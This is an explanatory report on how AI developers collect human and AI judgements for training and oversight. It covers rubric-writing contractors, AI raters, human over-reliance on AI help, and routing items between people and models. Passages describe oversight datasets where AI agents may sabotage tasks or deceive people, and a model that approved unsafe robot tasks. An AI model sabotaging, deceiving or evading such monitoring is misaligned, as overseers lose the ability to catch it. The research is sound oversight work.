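Some of the people who used to choose between answers now write rubrics. *You Could Be Next* (Josh Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes how this happened. Training on graded answers had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code works. AI companies wanted similar tests for law, finance and advertising copy, so they began paying professionals to write them.

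A contractor on such a project invents a request that someone might make, writes the ideal response, and turns it into a detailed checklist. This takes several hours. Other contractors review the checklists or use them to grade chatbot answers. Some projects accept only "stumpers", requests that the client's model fails.

For example, a rubric for a letter to a landlord might award three points for the correct notice period and two for citing the right clause, and deduct four for advising the tenant to stop paying rent. An AI rater can check these narrow criteria one by one and add up the points. Unlike a preference label, the total indicates how good the letter is in absolute terms, and the rater can use one rubric to score any number of attempts at the same letter.

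Developers use rubrics to test models as well as train them. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this to designing the bar exam for lawyers. Mercor runs its own index of how well models do in medicine, law, consulting and investment banking, and according to Fortune (2026), it grades them with rubrics its contractors helped create.

Rubric writers have to explain their judgements, which preference labelling doesn't require. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that RLHF suits intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". For example, a rater can prefer one joke to another without knowing why. Dzieza found one job advertisement for experts who could explain the humour of North American teenagers in clear and logical language. Anything the expert can't put into words is missing from the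 rubric, and it affects the score only if the AI rater happens to detect it.

Even with a rubric, an AI rater may not grade as people do. In the video project, Gemini also scored the hard pairs on a list of rubric dimensions. The developers kept its scores only if it preferred the same clip as the human annotators, gave that clip a higher score on every dimension the annotators had cited, and used the right format. This left 4,436 usable responses for 9,146 pairs, though formatting errors may explain some of the losses. By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, puts agreement between AI and human raters at 85–90%, without citing a source. That figure presumably describes a typical mix of pairs, including many easy ones.

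Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor offers dermatologists up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150. These are top rates for scarce skills. Mercor's daily payments average about $133 per contractor, though many work part-time.

Within a project, pay and conditions often get worse. One of Dzieza's interviewees enjoyed her first rubric project. A later project was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model in the same amount of time. Another worker's target time fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, and she secretly used chatbots to help. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project and offered them the same job at $16. In an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Fowler worked on seven projects on four platforms between February and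 April 2026, and each ended abruptly.

Much of this instability comes from how AI companies buy data. They order a batch, see how it affects the model, and then change or cancel the order. Dzieza's interviewees are not a random sample, but their accounts are consistent with Mercor's reply to him that project-based work can pause or end at any time.

The top rates fit Autor and Thompson's prediction that pay rises when automation removes the simpler work, but the pay cuts within projects don't. One likely reason for the cuts is that many professionals are short of other work, so vendors can easily replace anyone who leaves.

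Demand for expertise can also run out. A linguist told Dzieza that he had steady rubric work for a year, until the models improved so much that he could barely stump them. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and then the project ended. AI made his knowledge more valuable during the project, but each rubric he sold helped reduce the demand for more.

### The eight steps today

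The labelling steps have moved to AI at very different rates:

| Step | Who does it now | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write the guideline | People, often in more detail than before | Contractors write a rubric for a single prompt |
| Choose the prompts and responses | AI and people | Language models invented the scenarios in Tamber and colleagues' privacy project; contractors write stumpers |
| Read the responses | AI for most pairs | GPT-4o read every pair in Xu and colleagues' design, and people read 6–7% |
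| Check facts | AI for many simple claims | Jain and colleagues' AI rater was more accurate than individual crowd raters |
| Compare the responses | AI for clear pairs, people for many close ones | People labelled all the hard pairs for *VA-Judger* |
| Record the label | AI for most pairs | Lee and colleagues' direct scoring needs no preference label at all |
| Settle disagreements | People, or nobody | The traffic project drops the pairs its AI rater is unsure about |
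| Audit a sample | People, with AI choosing what they see | Skywork tests its reward model against human gold labels |

Disagreements between raters often disappear without anyone settling them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends three human raters per pair and advises developers to discard any pair with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is only 67%, so a single dissenter removes the pair. When one AI rater does all the labelling, no disagreement between raters can arise.

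### Is preference labelling automated?

AI has often replaced human labellers in judging individual pairs of responses, since many AI verdicts go straight into the training data. The main evidence for the broader claim that developers no longer need human labels is how often AI raters agree with people.

Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. If two human raters agree on 75% of pairs, an AI rater that matches people 75% of the time is as good as another person. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't report agreement between raters in their methods sections. The choice of pairs also affects the figures. For summaries, Lee and colleagues measured their AI rater's agreement with people only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident.

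An AI rater can also match the majority every time and still miss the minority's preferences. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 prefer response A to response B. With all 100 labels, the standard formula for a reward model fits best when A scores about 0.85 points higher than B, which gives a 70% probability of preferring A. If an AI rater always picks A, its labels leave out the 30 people who preferred B. A wider gap then always fits better, and the reward model's predicted probability of preferring A moves close to 100%.

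Graded labels like those of Lee and colleagues would solve this if the AI rater's probabilities matched how people divide. Lail's results suggest they may not. In August 2026 he asked a recent OpenAI model to predict how the 100 annotators of ChaosNLI had split. For a typical item, roughly 24 of the 100 would have had to change their answers to make the prediction right, about three times as many as chance variation between annotators would produce. The model's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. The annotators disagreed about what sentences mean, and an AI rater might do better or worse at predicting disagreements about taste or values.

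Human labels don't automatically protect minority views either. A project loses those views if it averages its raters' labels or discards every pair on which raters disagree. To preserve them, it would have to keep the dissenting labels and train on them.

Agreement figures describe the kinds of material that people have already labelled, so they don't show how well AI labels match human ones on new kinds of request. HH-RLHF and TL;DR had been public for years when GPT-4o labelled them, and the model may have seen parts of them in training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI rater prefers a response and the probability that people do. Collecting more AI labels gives a more precise estimate of the AI's preferences but doesn't reduce this bias. To detect it on a new kind of request, a developer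 needs some new human labels for that kind of request.

An AI rater can agree more closely with human raters by making the same mistakes they do. Suppose human raters choose the worse answer in 20 of 100 pairs because it is longer. An AI rater that always chooses the better answer agrees with them on 80 pairs, while one that makes the same 20 mistakes agrees on all 100. A developer who selects AI raters by agreement will therefore choose the less accurate one. To detect the error, the developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on ordinary raters' impressions, such as running the code or having experts check an answer against its sources.

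## Whether AI help makes a human judgement better

Developers often give AI help to the people who still do oversight tasks, hoping to make their judgements more accurate. People who see an AI system's answer tend to shift their own towards it, which corrects some of their mistakes but also replaces some of their right answers with the AI's wrong ones. AI help can therefore make people more accurate overall and still leave the developer knowing less about where the AI fails.

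### How to measure the effect

Human accuracy, the share of items a person gets right, is the most obvious measure. AI help has opposite effects on accuracy for items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong, so it is worth looking at the two separately.

The correction rate is the share of items the AI gets wrong that the human gets right. People over-rely on the AI if this rate is lower with its help than without it. They under-rely on it if, even with its help, they give wrong answers on items the AI gets right. The same people can easily do both, accepting bad advice on some items and ignoring good advice on others.

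*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that some researchers measure reliance by how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, which they call the "switch fraction". Counting how often people agree with the AI doesn't measure reliance, because they may have reached the same answer by themselves. For numerical estimates, these researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 80 and settles on 50 has moved a quarter of the way.

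It is also useful to know how much the person and the AI could achieve between them. Imagine an ideal chooser who picks the right answer whenever either of them has it. No real procedure can do this reliably, so the ideal chooser's accuracy is an upper limit for any method that chooses between the two answers. To calculate it, let *b* be the share of items that both get right, *a* the share that only the AI gets right, and *h* the share that only the human gets right:

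AI accuracy = b + a

human accuracy = b + h

ideal chooser's accuracy = b + a + h

The AI and people both get a share *b* of the items right, only the AI gets a share *a* right, and only people get a share *h* right. The more accurate source alone scores *b* plus the larger of *a* and *h*. An ideal chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either source has it, also gets the smaller share, so the gain is min(*a*, *h*). If the AI is more accurate, the gain is *h*, and a developer loses those same items when people start to copy the AI.

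### A gain that hides a loss

Suppose people and an AI system judge the same 1,000 items, and the AI is right on 800 of them. People first work alone, and then a similar group works with the AI's help:

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 620 | 730 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 70 |
| Only the human right | 80 | 30 |
| Neither right | 120 | 170 |
| Human accuracy | 70% | 76% |
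| Correction rate | 40% (80 of 200) | 15% (30 of 200) |
| Ideal chooser's accuracy | 88% | 83% |

With AI help, people get 110 more items right where the AI is right, and 50 fewer where it is wrong. Their accuracy rises by six points, but they are still less accurate than the AI alone, and the most they could add to the AI's accuracy falls from eight points to three. Someone who measured only the change in people's accuracy would see the help as a success.

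The loss matters in practice because a disagreement between a person and an AI is an easy way to notice that one of them is wrong. Suppose each item has two possible answers, and an expert who is always right settles every disagreement. Without AI help, people and the AI disagree on 260 items, and the expert brings accuracy up to 88%. With AI help, they disagree on only 100, so the expert has much less to do, but accuracy reaches only 83%. The remaining 170 errors are mistakes that people and the AI share, so the expert never sees them.

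The same kind of help would make people worse on harder material. In this example, they gain 13.75 percentage points on items the AI gets right and lose 25 points on items it gets wrong, so the gains outweigh the losses only if the AI is right on more than about 65% of items. If a developer has removed the easy items and the AI is right on only 60% of the rest, people would do better without it.

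### What most experiments find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Afroogh and colleagues cite. It reports each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' scores divided by the typical spread of those scores. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

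Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 review for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI help scored 0.53 higher than people without it, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong, but the overall pattern is the same as in the 2024 review.

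Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included a measurement of the AI working alone, so most experiments on human-AI collaboration can't show whether the people in them improved on the AI's own performance.

Results varied widely between experiments. People and AI did better by both standards when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. People also improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish causes. The larger improvement with explanations could also reflect over-reliance, since an explanation that makes people copy a mostly accurate AI will raise their average score.

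CriticGPT, an early attempt to help people with oversight itself, had the same limit. OpenAI presented the model in 2024, and it wrote critiques that pointed out bugs in AI-written code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it could not outperform the AI alone. They also mention that a critic that catches more real faults tends to invent more too.

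### Ten ways to check a fact

Jain and colleagues combined hybridisation with rater assistance and got more accurate results than either the AI or the people alone. They used 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Their AI rater, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The crowd raters were more accurate as a group than individually, but their majority vote, with five or six ratings per sentence on average, was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater. An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI rater.

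The AI rater was 62% confident or less on 280 of the sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the crowd majority was right on 71.3%. Using the crowd's verdicts for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct verdicts out of 1,918 than the AI gave alone.

Jain and colleagues then asked whether AI help could make people better at these difficult sentences, even though the AI was worse at them than people were. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the AI's output:

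- search results alone
- search results and the quotes the AI had selected as evidence
- combinations of the evidence with the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence score
- the verdict without the evidence, either alone or with the confidence score
- two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

All the groups with help also saw warnings that the AI's material could be misleading.

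Only the evidence, shown with the search results, produced a statistically significant improvement over no help. The reason becomes clear when the sentences are split by whether the AI's verdict was right:

| What raters saw | Rater accuracy where the AI was right | Rater accuracy where the AI was wrong | Rater accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
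| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict did best where the AI was right and much worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out. As in the 1,000-item example, average accuracy rose slightly, but the raters became less able to correct the AI's errors. Someone who could always pick the right answer when either the AI or an individual unaided rater gave it would have been right on about 85% of the 280 sentences. The figure is about 78% with raters who had seen the reasoning and verdict, and about 86% with raters who had seen only the evidence.

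Evidence probably worked because the AI's searching was more reliable than its conclusions. Even when its verdict was wrong, the quotes it found could be accurate and relevant, and the rater had to decide what they proved. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, summarises earlier research on people as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise. A rater can quickly check a short quote against a claim, but checking a chain of reasoning can take as long as doing the research from scratch.

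Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its confidence score also over-relied on the AI, even though its confidence in these sentences was never above 62%. In principle, raters should be able to use the score to judge when to be careful. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller negative effect, which could have been due to chance.

Neither search results without selected quotes nor the two opposing outputs made a significant difference. Raters with either kind of help did about as well as unaided raters whether the AI was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the help.

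AI help did not save time either. Every form of it made raters slower, and raters who had only the search results took longest.

To get more ratings per sentence, the researchers ran the evidence version again with 264 people. The participants' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Using those votes for the difficult sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, the best result in the initial experiments.

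Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the results, which tends to make a method look better than it is. People who had taken part in earlier rounds could also join the final group, whereas the 89.3% result came from the first round, so some of the improvement between the two may have come from practice.

### Why the benefit disappeared

By a later round of the same experiments, practice had improved the raters about as much as the evidence had. The raters came from the same pool but had done more fact-checking by then. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. On the difficult sentences, their accuracy had risen from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment to 74.1%.

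Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. Combining the AI's verdicts with the raters' majority votes gave 90.3% accuracy when the raters had no help and 90.5% when they had the evidence. Seeing the AI's full output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now reduced individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The experiment doesn't show why, but a likely explanation is that experienced raters had learned to find for themselves the kind of evidence the AI used to find for them. They also made fewer mistakes for the AI to correct and gave more right answers that it could wrongly overrule. The AI had not changed, so following its verdicts was worse for their accuracy than before.

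A developer who tests an assistant on new raters and then leaves it switched on could therefore make experienced raters worse. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep some raters working without help and regularly compare the two groups. The benefit of hybridisation lasted longer. Even after practice, people were less accurate than the AI over the whole set but still more accurate on the difficult sentences.

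Better pay did not have the same effect as practice. In a separate test, raters who reached 80% accuracy received a bonus equal to their hourly wage. Unaided raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on them even with the bonus.

### Research that confirms the AI's mistakes

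Jain and colleagues' raters spent a few minutes on each sentence. People with more time might catch more of the AI's mistakes, and an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had suggested that even a conversation with the AI was enough to catch more of them. People who could question a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone, and Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

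In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) obtained the transcripts and found a different pattern. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered without asking the model when they knew the answer, and otherwise trusted it.

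A person who answers the questions they know and copies the AI on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating any of the AI's answers. Suppose the person knows 20 of 100 answers, and the AI gets 60 right, including 12 of those 20. The person's 20 correct answers plus the AI's 48 on the other questions make 68. Once a newer model also knows those 20 answers, the person no longer improves on the AI's score.

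The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, even if the conversations helped. The pattern did not appear in the other task, where people answered questions about long stories they did not have time to read in full. Still, the reanalysis removes much of the reason to believe that people in the factual task succeeded by catching the model's errors.

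For their own main experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which people would have little knowledge to contribute. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, or translation into Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right.

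For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They gave a second estimate after reading GPT-4's answer, and a final one after researching the question online for about twenty minutes without AI. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Copying GPT-4's answers without any research would have scored 75%. Experts who looked at the items GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

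Online research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their written comments suggest that this happened because many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and took this as a sign that the AI was right. But a non-expert can easily spend twenty minutes on a specialised legal or medical question without finding the decisive source. Recchia and colleagues see the participants' reasoning as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

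The research was of some use, since participants moved towards GPT-4's answer more when it was right than when it was wrong. But the difference was too small to make them more accurate than GPT-4.

An earlier, longer version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) also describes ten people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the people with AI help. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two scored among the lowest of anyone. Ten people are too few to show how accurate unaided research is on average, but their results raise the possibility that seeing the AI's answer makes good researchers less accurate and weak ones more accurate.

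Recchia and colleagues used non-experts, an old model and simple forms of help, and they acknowledge that experts or better methods could give different results. Their experiment is still fairly close to the situation of an auditor who investigates an unfamiliar system after reading an AI-written conclusion about it.

### Suggested labels where there is no right answer

Many oversight tasks have no answer key. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied one such task with 410 crowd workers. The workers read excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston and marked the themes that came up, such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

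Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by GPT-4 or the open model Llama 3.1. These labels appeared as a list under the text, as a list that named AI as its source, or already highlighted on the form. The suggestions did not make workers faster, although those who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Most groups that saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. Workers adopted the suggestions often enough to significantly change the overall distribution of labels.

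Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person sees. It is hard to notice in subjective work because the suggested label is usually defensible. The workers were not careless, since they failed simple checks of understanding about as often with suggestions as without them.

Anchoring is most harmful when developers use the labels to test the AI that suggested them. Suppose an AI's labels match those of unaided people on 60 of 100 excerpts. If people who see its suggestions accept them on another 15, its score rises to 75 although the AI has not changed. Schroeder and colleagues found that an AI's measured performance rose significantly when they scored it against labels made with its help.

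Their workers labelled themes rather than choosing between responses, so the effect on preference labels could be larger or smaller. But there is a similar risk in a project such as Skywork's. If the people who make the human labels can see the AI's verdicts, checking the AI rater against those labels will make it look better than it is.

### Showing people both sides

One possible remedy is to give people arguments for each answer instead of only one. This is a simple form of debate, in which AI systems argue opposing positions and a person judges between them. A related proposal, "Evaluative AI", makes no recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as a system that presents evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the person.

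Experiments with opposing arguments have had mixed results. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right on only 64.9% of the difficult sentences, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. This may not have been a fair test, because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and the two outputs together were twice as long as any other form of help.

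Recchia and colleagues tested opposing arguments in a preliminary experiment with 192 people. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5 about four difficult questions, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time. But people who had read both arguments did significantly better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, and they did not seem to do worse on the questions it got right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

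Rahman et al. (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, report a clearer success. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after either a debate between AI systems or advice from a single AI. Debate improved accuracy by 4–10%. Judges who already held mainstream views benefited most, but those who started with the wrong view of a claim also became somewhat more accurate.

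A result like this depends on how good the single adviser is. Recchia and colleagues point out that in several earlier studies, the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes it easy to beat. A real AI system that picks its own answer may be right far more often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with such a method than with a leading model that gave its own answer and reasons.

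Debate could also become less reliable as models get more persuasive. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, note that debate gives models an incentive to persuade the judge, and the most persuasive argument isn't always true.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a "cognitive forcing" technique, because it makes people think about the problem before they can rely on advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes the same order of work for accountants, but treats it as an open question whether an initial estimate protects people from bad advice or makes them cling to a wrong first answer.

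Recchia and colleagues' participants all gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its mistakes. The experiment had no group that skipped the first estimate, so estimating first may still have reduced their over-reliance.

Even if judging before seeing the AI's answer doesn't improve people's final answers, it gives the developer a record of what they thought on their own. In the 1,000-item example, AI help reduces the ideal chooser's accuracy from 88% to 83% because people abandon right answers that the AI didn't have. If the developer keeps both the first and revised answers, those right answers are still in the data. The developer can also compare the two sets to see how often people switched, and in which direction.

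A person's first answer is worth keeping only if they had a real chance to work it out. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, first answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. In their main experiment, people also gave a first impression and saw the AI's answer before doing their research. It might be better for people to research first, record an answer and then look at the AI's.

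The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers give a rough idea of how much this could help. They were right 73% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would have been right on about 93% of the questions. The true figure is probably lower, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for an AI too. Researching first would also take the full human effort on every item, so it makes most sense for difficult items and for the samples that developers use to check their AI raters.

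## Whether the cases people judge better can be found in advance

A developer with a good AI rater could use people only for the items they judge better than the AI does. This approach assumes that people and the AI make mistakes on different items, and that something observable in advance, such as the AI's confidence, predicts which of them will be right. If so, sending each item to whichever is more likely to judge it correctly should give more accurate results than using the AI for everything.

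How well this works depends only on the items where exactly one of them is right:

accuracy with routing = AI accuracy + h′ − a′

Here h′ is the share of all items that are sent to people and only people get right, and a′ is the share of all items that are sent to people and only the AI gets right. Sending people an item that they and the AI would both get right, or both get wrong, costs money without changing accuracy.

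Two projects from 2026 tested the idea on a wide range of tasks: *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, a different team from the one behind RLTHF) and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues). Jain, whose fact-checking experiments had shown a gain from routing, directed both.

### Mistakes on different items

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 items from nine datasets, including graduate-level science questions, facts to look up on the web, questions about long stories, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times. The researchers took its most common answer as the AI's answer and the majority view of three crowd raters as the human answer. They dropped a dataset on which the AI scored almost perfectly and set aside some items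 for tuning, which left 952 test items. The AI was right on 68.9% of these and people on 49.9%. People were right and the AI was wrong on 85 items (8.9%).

If people and AI had made unrelated mistakes, there would have been about 148 such items. They do err on different items, but much less often than their separate scores suggest, because many questions are hard for both.

Shi and colleagues found more room for people to contribute. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI safety, again with three people per item. People were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, people were right and Claude was wrong, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

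Part of the difference between 8.9% and 12.7% comes from how the two teams chose their tasks. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI was well ahead of ordinary people. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which both people and AI made mistakes, so they excluded datasets that a test model got more than 70% right. One excluded dataset tested the ability to find hidden backdoors in code, and the model scored 95.8% on it. Neither 8.9% nor 12.7% measures how often people would correct an AI in ordinary oversight work.

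People were nevertheless more useful partners for Sonnet than Google's Gemini 3 Flash was. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the human raters, but it shared more of Sonnet's mistakes. On the test items, an ideal chooser between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for one choosing between Sonnet and people.

The ideal chooser's score also includes lucky guesses, which can raise it substantially on yes-or-no questions. In Xu and colleagues' results, the largest apparent opportunity was on SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent may be sabotaging its assigned task. The AI was right on 57.8% of the 64 test items, and an ideal chooser would have scored 79.7%. But if coin flips had replaced the people's answers, the ideal chooser would still have scored about 79%, because a coin flip would be right on about half of the AI's mistakes. People alone scored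 only 42.2%, so most of the opportunity may be luck that no router could predict.

Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. Xu and colleagues counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive only if the sabotage succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed could count as innocent. Shi and colleagues found a transcript where raters who called the agent suspicious were scored as wrong, even though it had leaked data.

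### Calibration and discrimination

The simplest way to choose between the two judges is to set a confidence threshold, as Jain and colleagues did. Whether this works depends on a property of the scores that is easily confused with calibration.

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy on average, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. It discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 items and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which items to send to people. A second AI reports 99% on all its right answers and 95% on all its wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, but sending people every answer below 97% would give them all of its mistakes and none of its right answers.

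Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Rescaling the scores can fix poor calibration, but it can't improve discrimination because it leaves the scores in the same order.

Xu and colleagues compared 39 ways of calculating GPT-5-mini's confidence, including rescaled versions. The best reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the mixed tasks, but all 39 were close to 0.5 on the three deception datasets. The model was wrong on about 40% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts but still highly confident.

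Results for mixed tasks can also be misleading. If a model is both less confident and less accurate on puzzles than on trivia, its AUROC over the whole mixture rises, even if its confidence is no higher for right answers to puzzles than for wrong ones. Shi and colleagues point out this problem and report a similar one with calibration. Rescaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 4–9 percentage points over all tasks together, but the gap stayed at 14–18 points within single datasets. A developer usually needs a router for one stream of similar items, so the figures for single datasets are more relevant.

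Even confidence that discriminates well only separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. It doesn't show whether people would do better. Xu and colleagues' test items illustrate the difficulty:

| Who was right | Items | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The AI was least confident on the items that people also got wrong. A low confidence threshold therefore mostly sends people items they can't answer, and raising it adds items that only the AI gets right.

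### Four more right answers

Items that only the AI got right outnumbered items that only people got right by about three to one. To improve on the AI, a router therefore had to send people more than three times as large a share of the items only people got right as of the items only the AI got right.

Xu and colleagues tried several rules for deciding which items to send to people. One used a threshold for the AI's confidence, and another sent an item to people only if the AI was unsure and the people were confident. The best rules raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, which is four more right answers out of 952. Three of the four were on web-search questions and one was on a science question. Only 9 of the 85 items that people got right and the AI got wrong were sent to people, because the AI's average confidence on the other 76 was 70%.

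A better choice of threshold would not have helped much. Even the best threshold for the test items, chosen using the correct answers, would have reached only 69.5%. The experiment was also too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points. The researchers estimated that it had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The experiment may have reduced the gain by letting the supposedly unaided participants use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. If many used them, their mistakes would have become more like GPT-5-mini's, and they would have had fewer corrections to offer.

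### Results by kind of task

Shi and colleagues tested routing on 3,163 items they had not used for tuning. The table shows results for Sonnet and unaided people. The routing rule here compares how often Sonnet gave the same answer in five attempts with how much the three people agreed. It then takes the more consistent side's answer, or Sonnet's if they tie.

| Task | Items | People | Sonnet | Ideal chooser | With routing |
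|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which statements about a culture are true | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 83.7% | 74.2% |
| Should a household robot refuse this task | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Which of two replies did the user prefer | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| Is an AI's message deceptive | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% | 48.0% |
| Facts to look up on the web | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 91.2% | 85.8% |
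| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% | 60.5% | 47.5% |
| Is an agent sabotaging its task | 106 | about 61% | 68.9% | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| When law or medicine justifies treating groups differently | 58 | 37.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% | 79.3% |
| All | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 79.1% | 67.9% |

Across all items, routing raised Sonnet's accuracy by 0.9 points, or about 29 more correct answers, almost all of them on the two factual tasks. This gain is probably real, but it is less than a tenth of what perfect routing would have added.

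In Shi and colleagues' main result, however, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than using either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. They averaged over 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method, AI model and type of human help. For each combination, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favors routing. The average gives small datasets the same weight as large ones. Where people are more accurate than the AI, as on the robot tasks, it compares routing with people alone.

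Confidence routing achieved little. Using people for all the robot tasks and Sonnet for everything else would have gained about 33 right answers over Sonnet alone, slightly more than the confidence rule gained over the whole set. Routing did badly on the robot tasks because Sonnet was often consistently wrong. On 39 unsafe tasks that people correctly refused, Sonnet answered all five times that the robot should go ahead, so the rule kept its answer.

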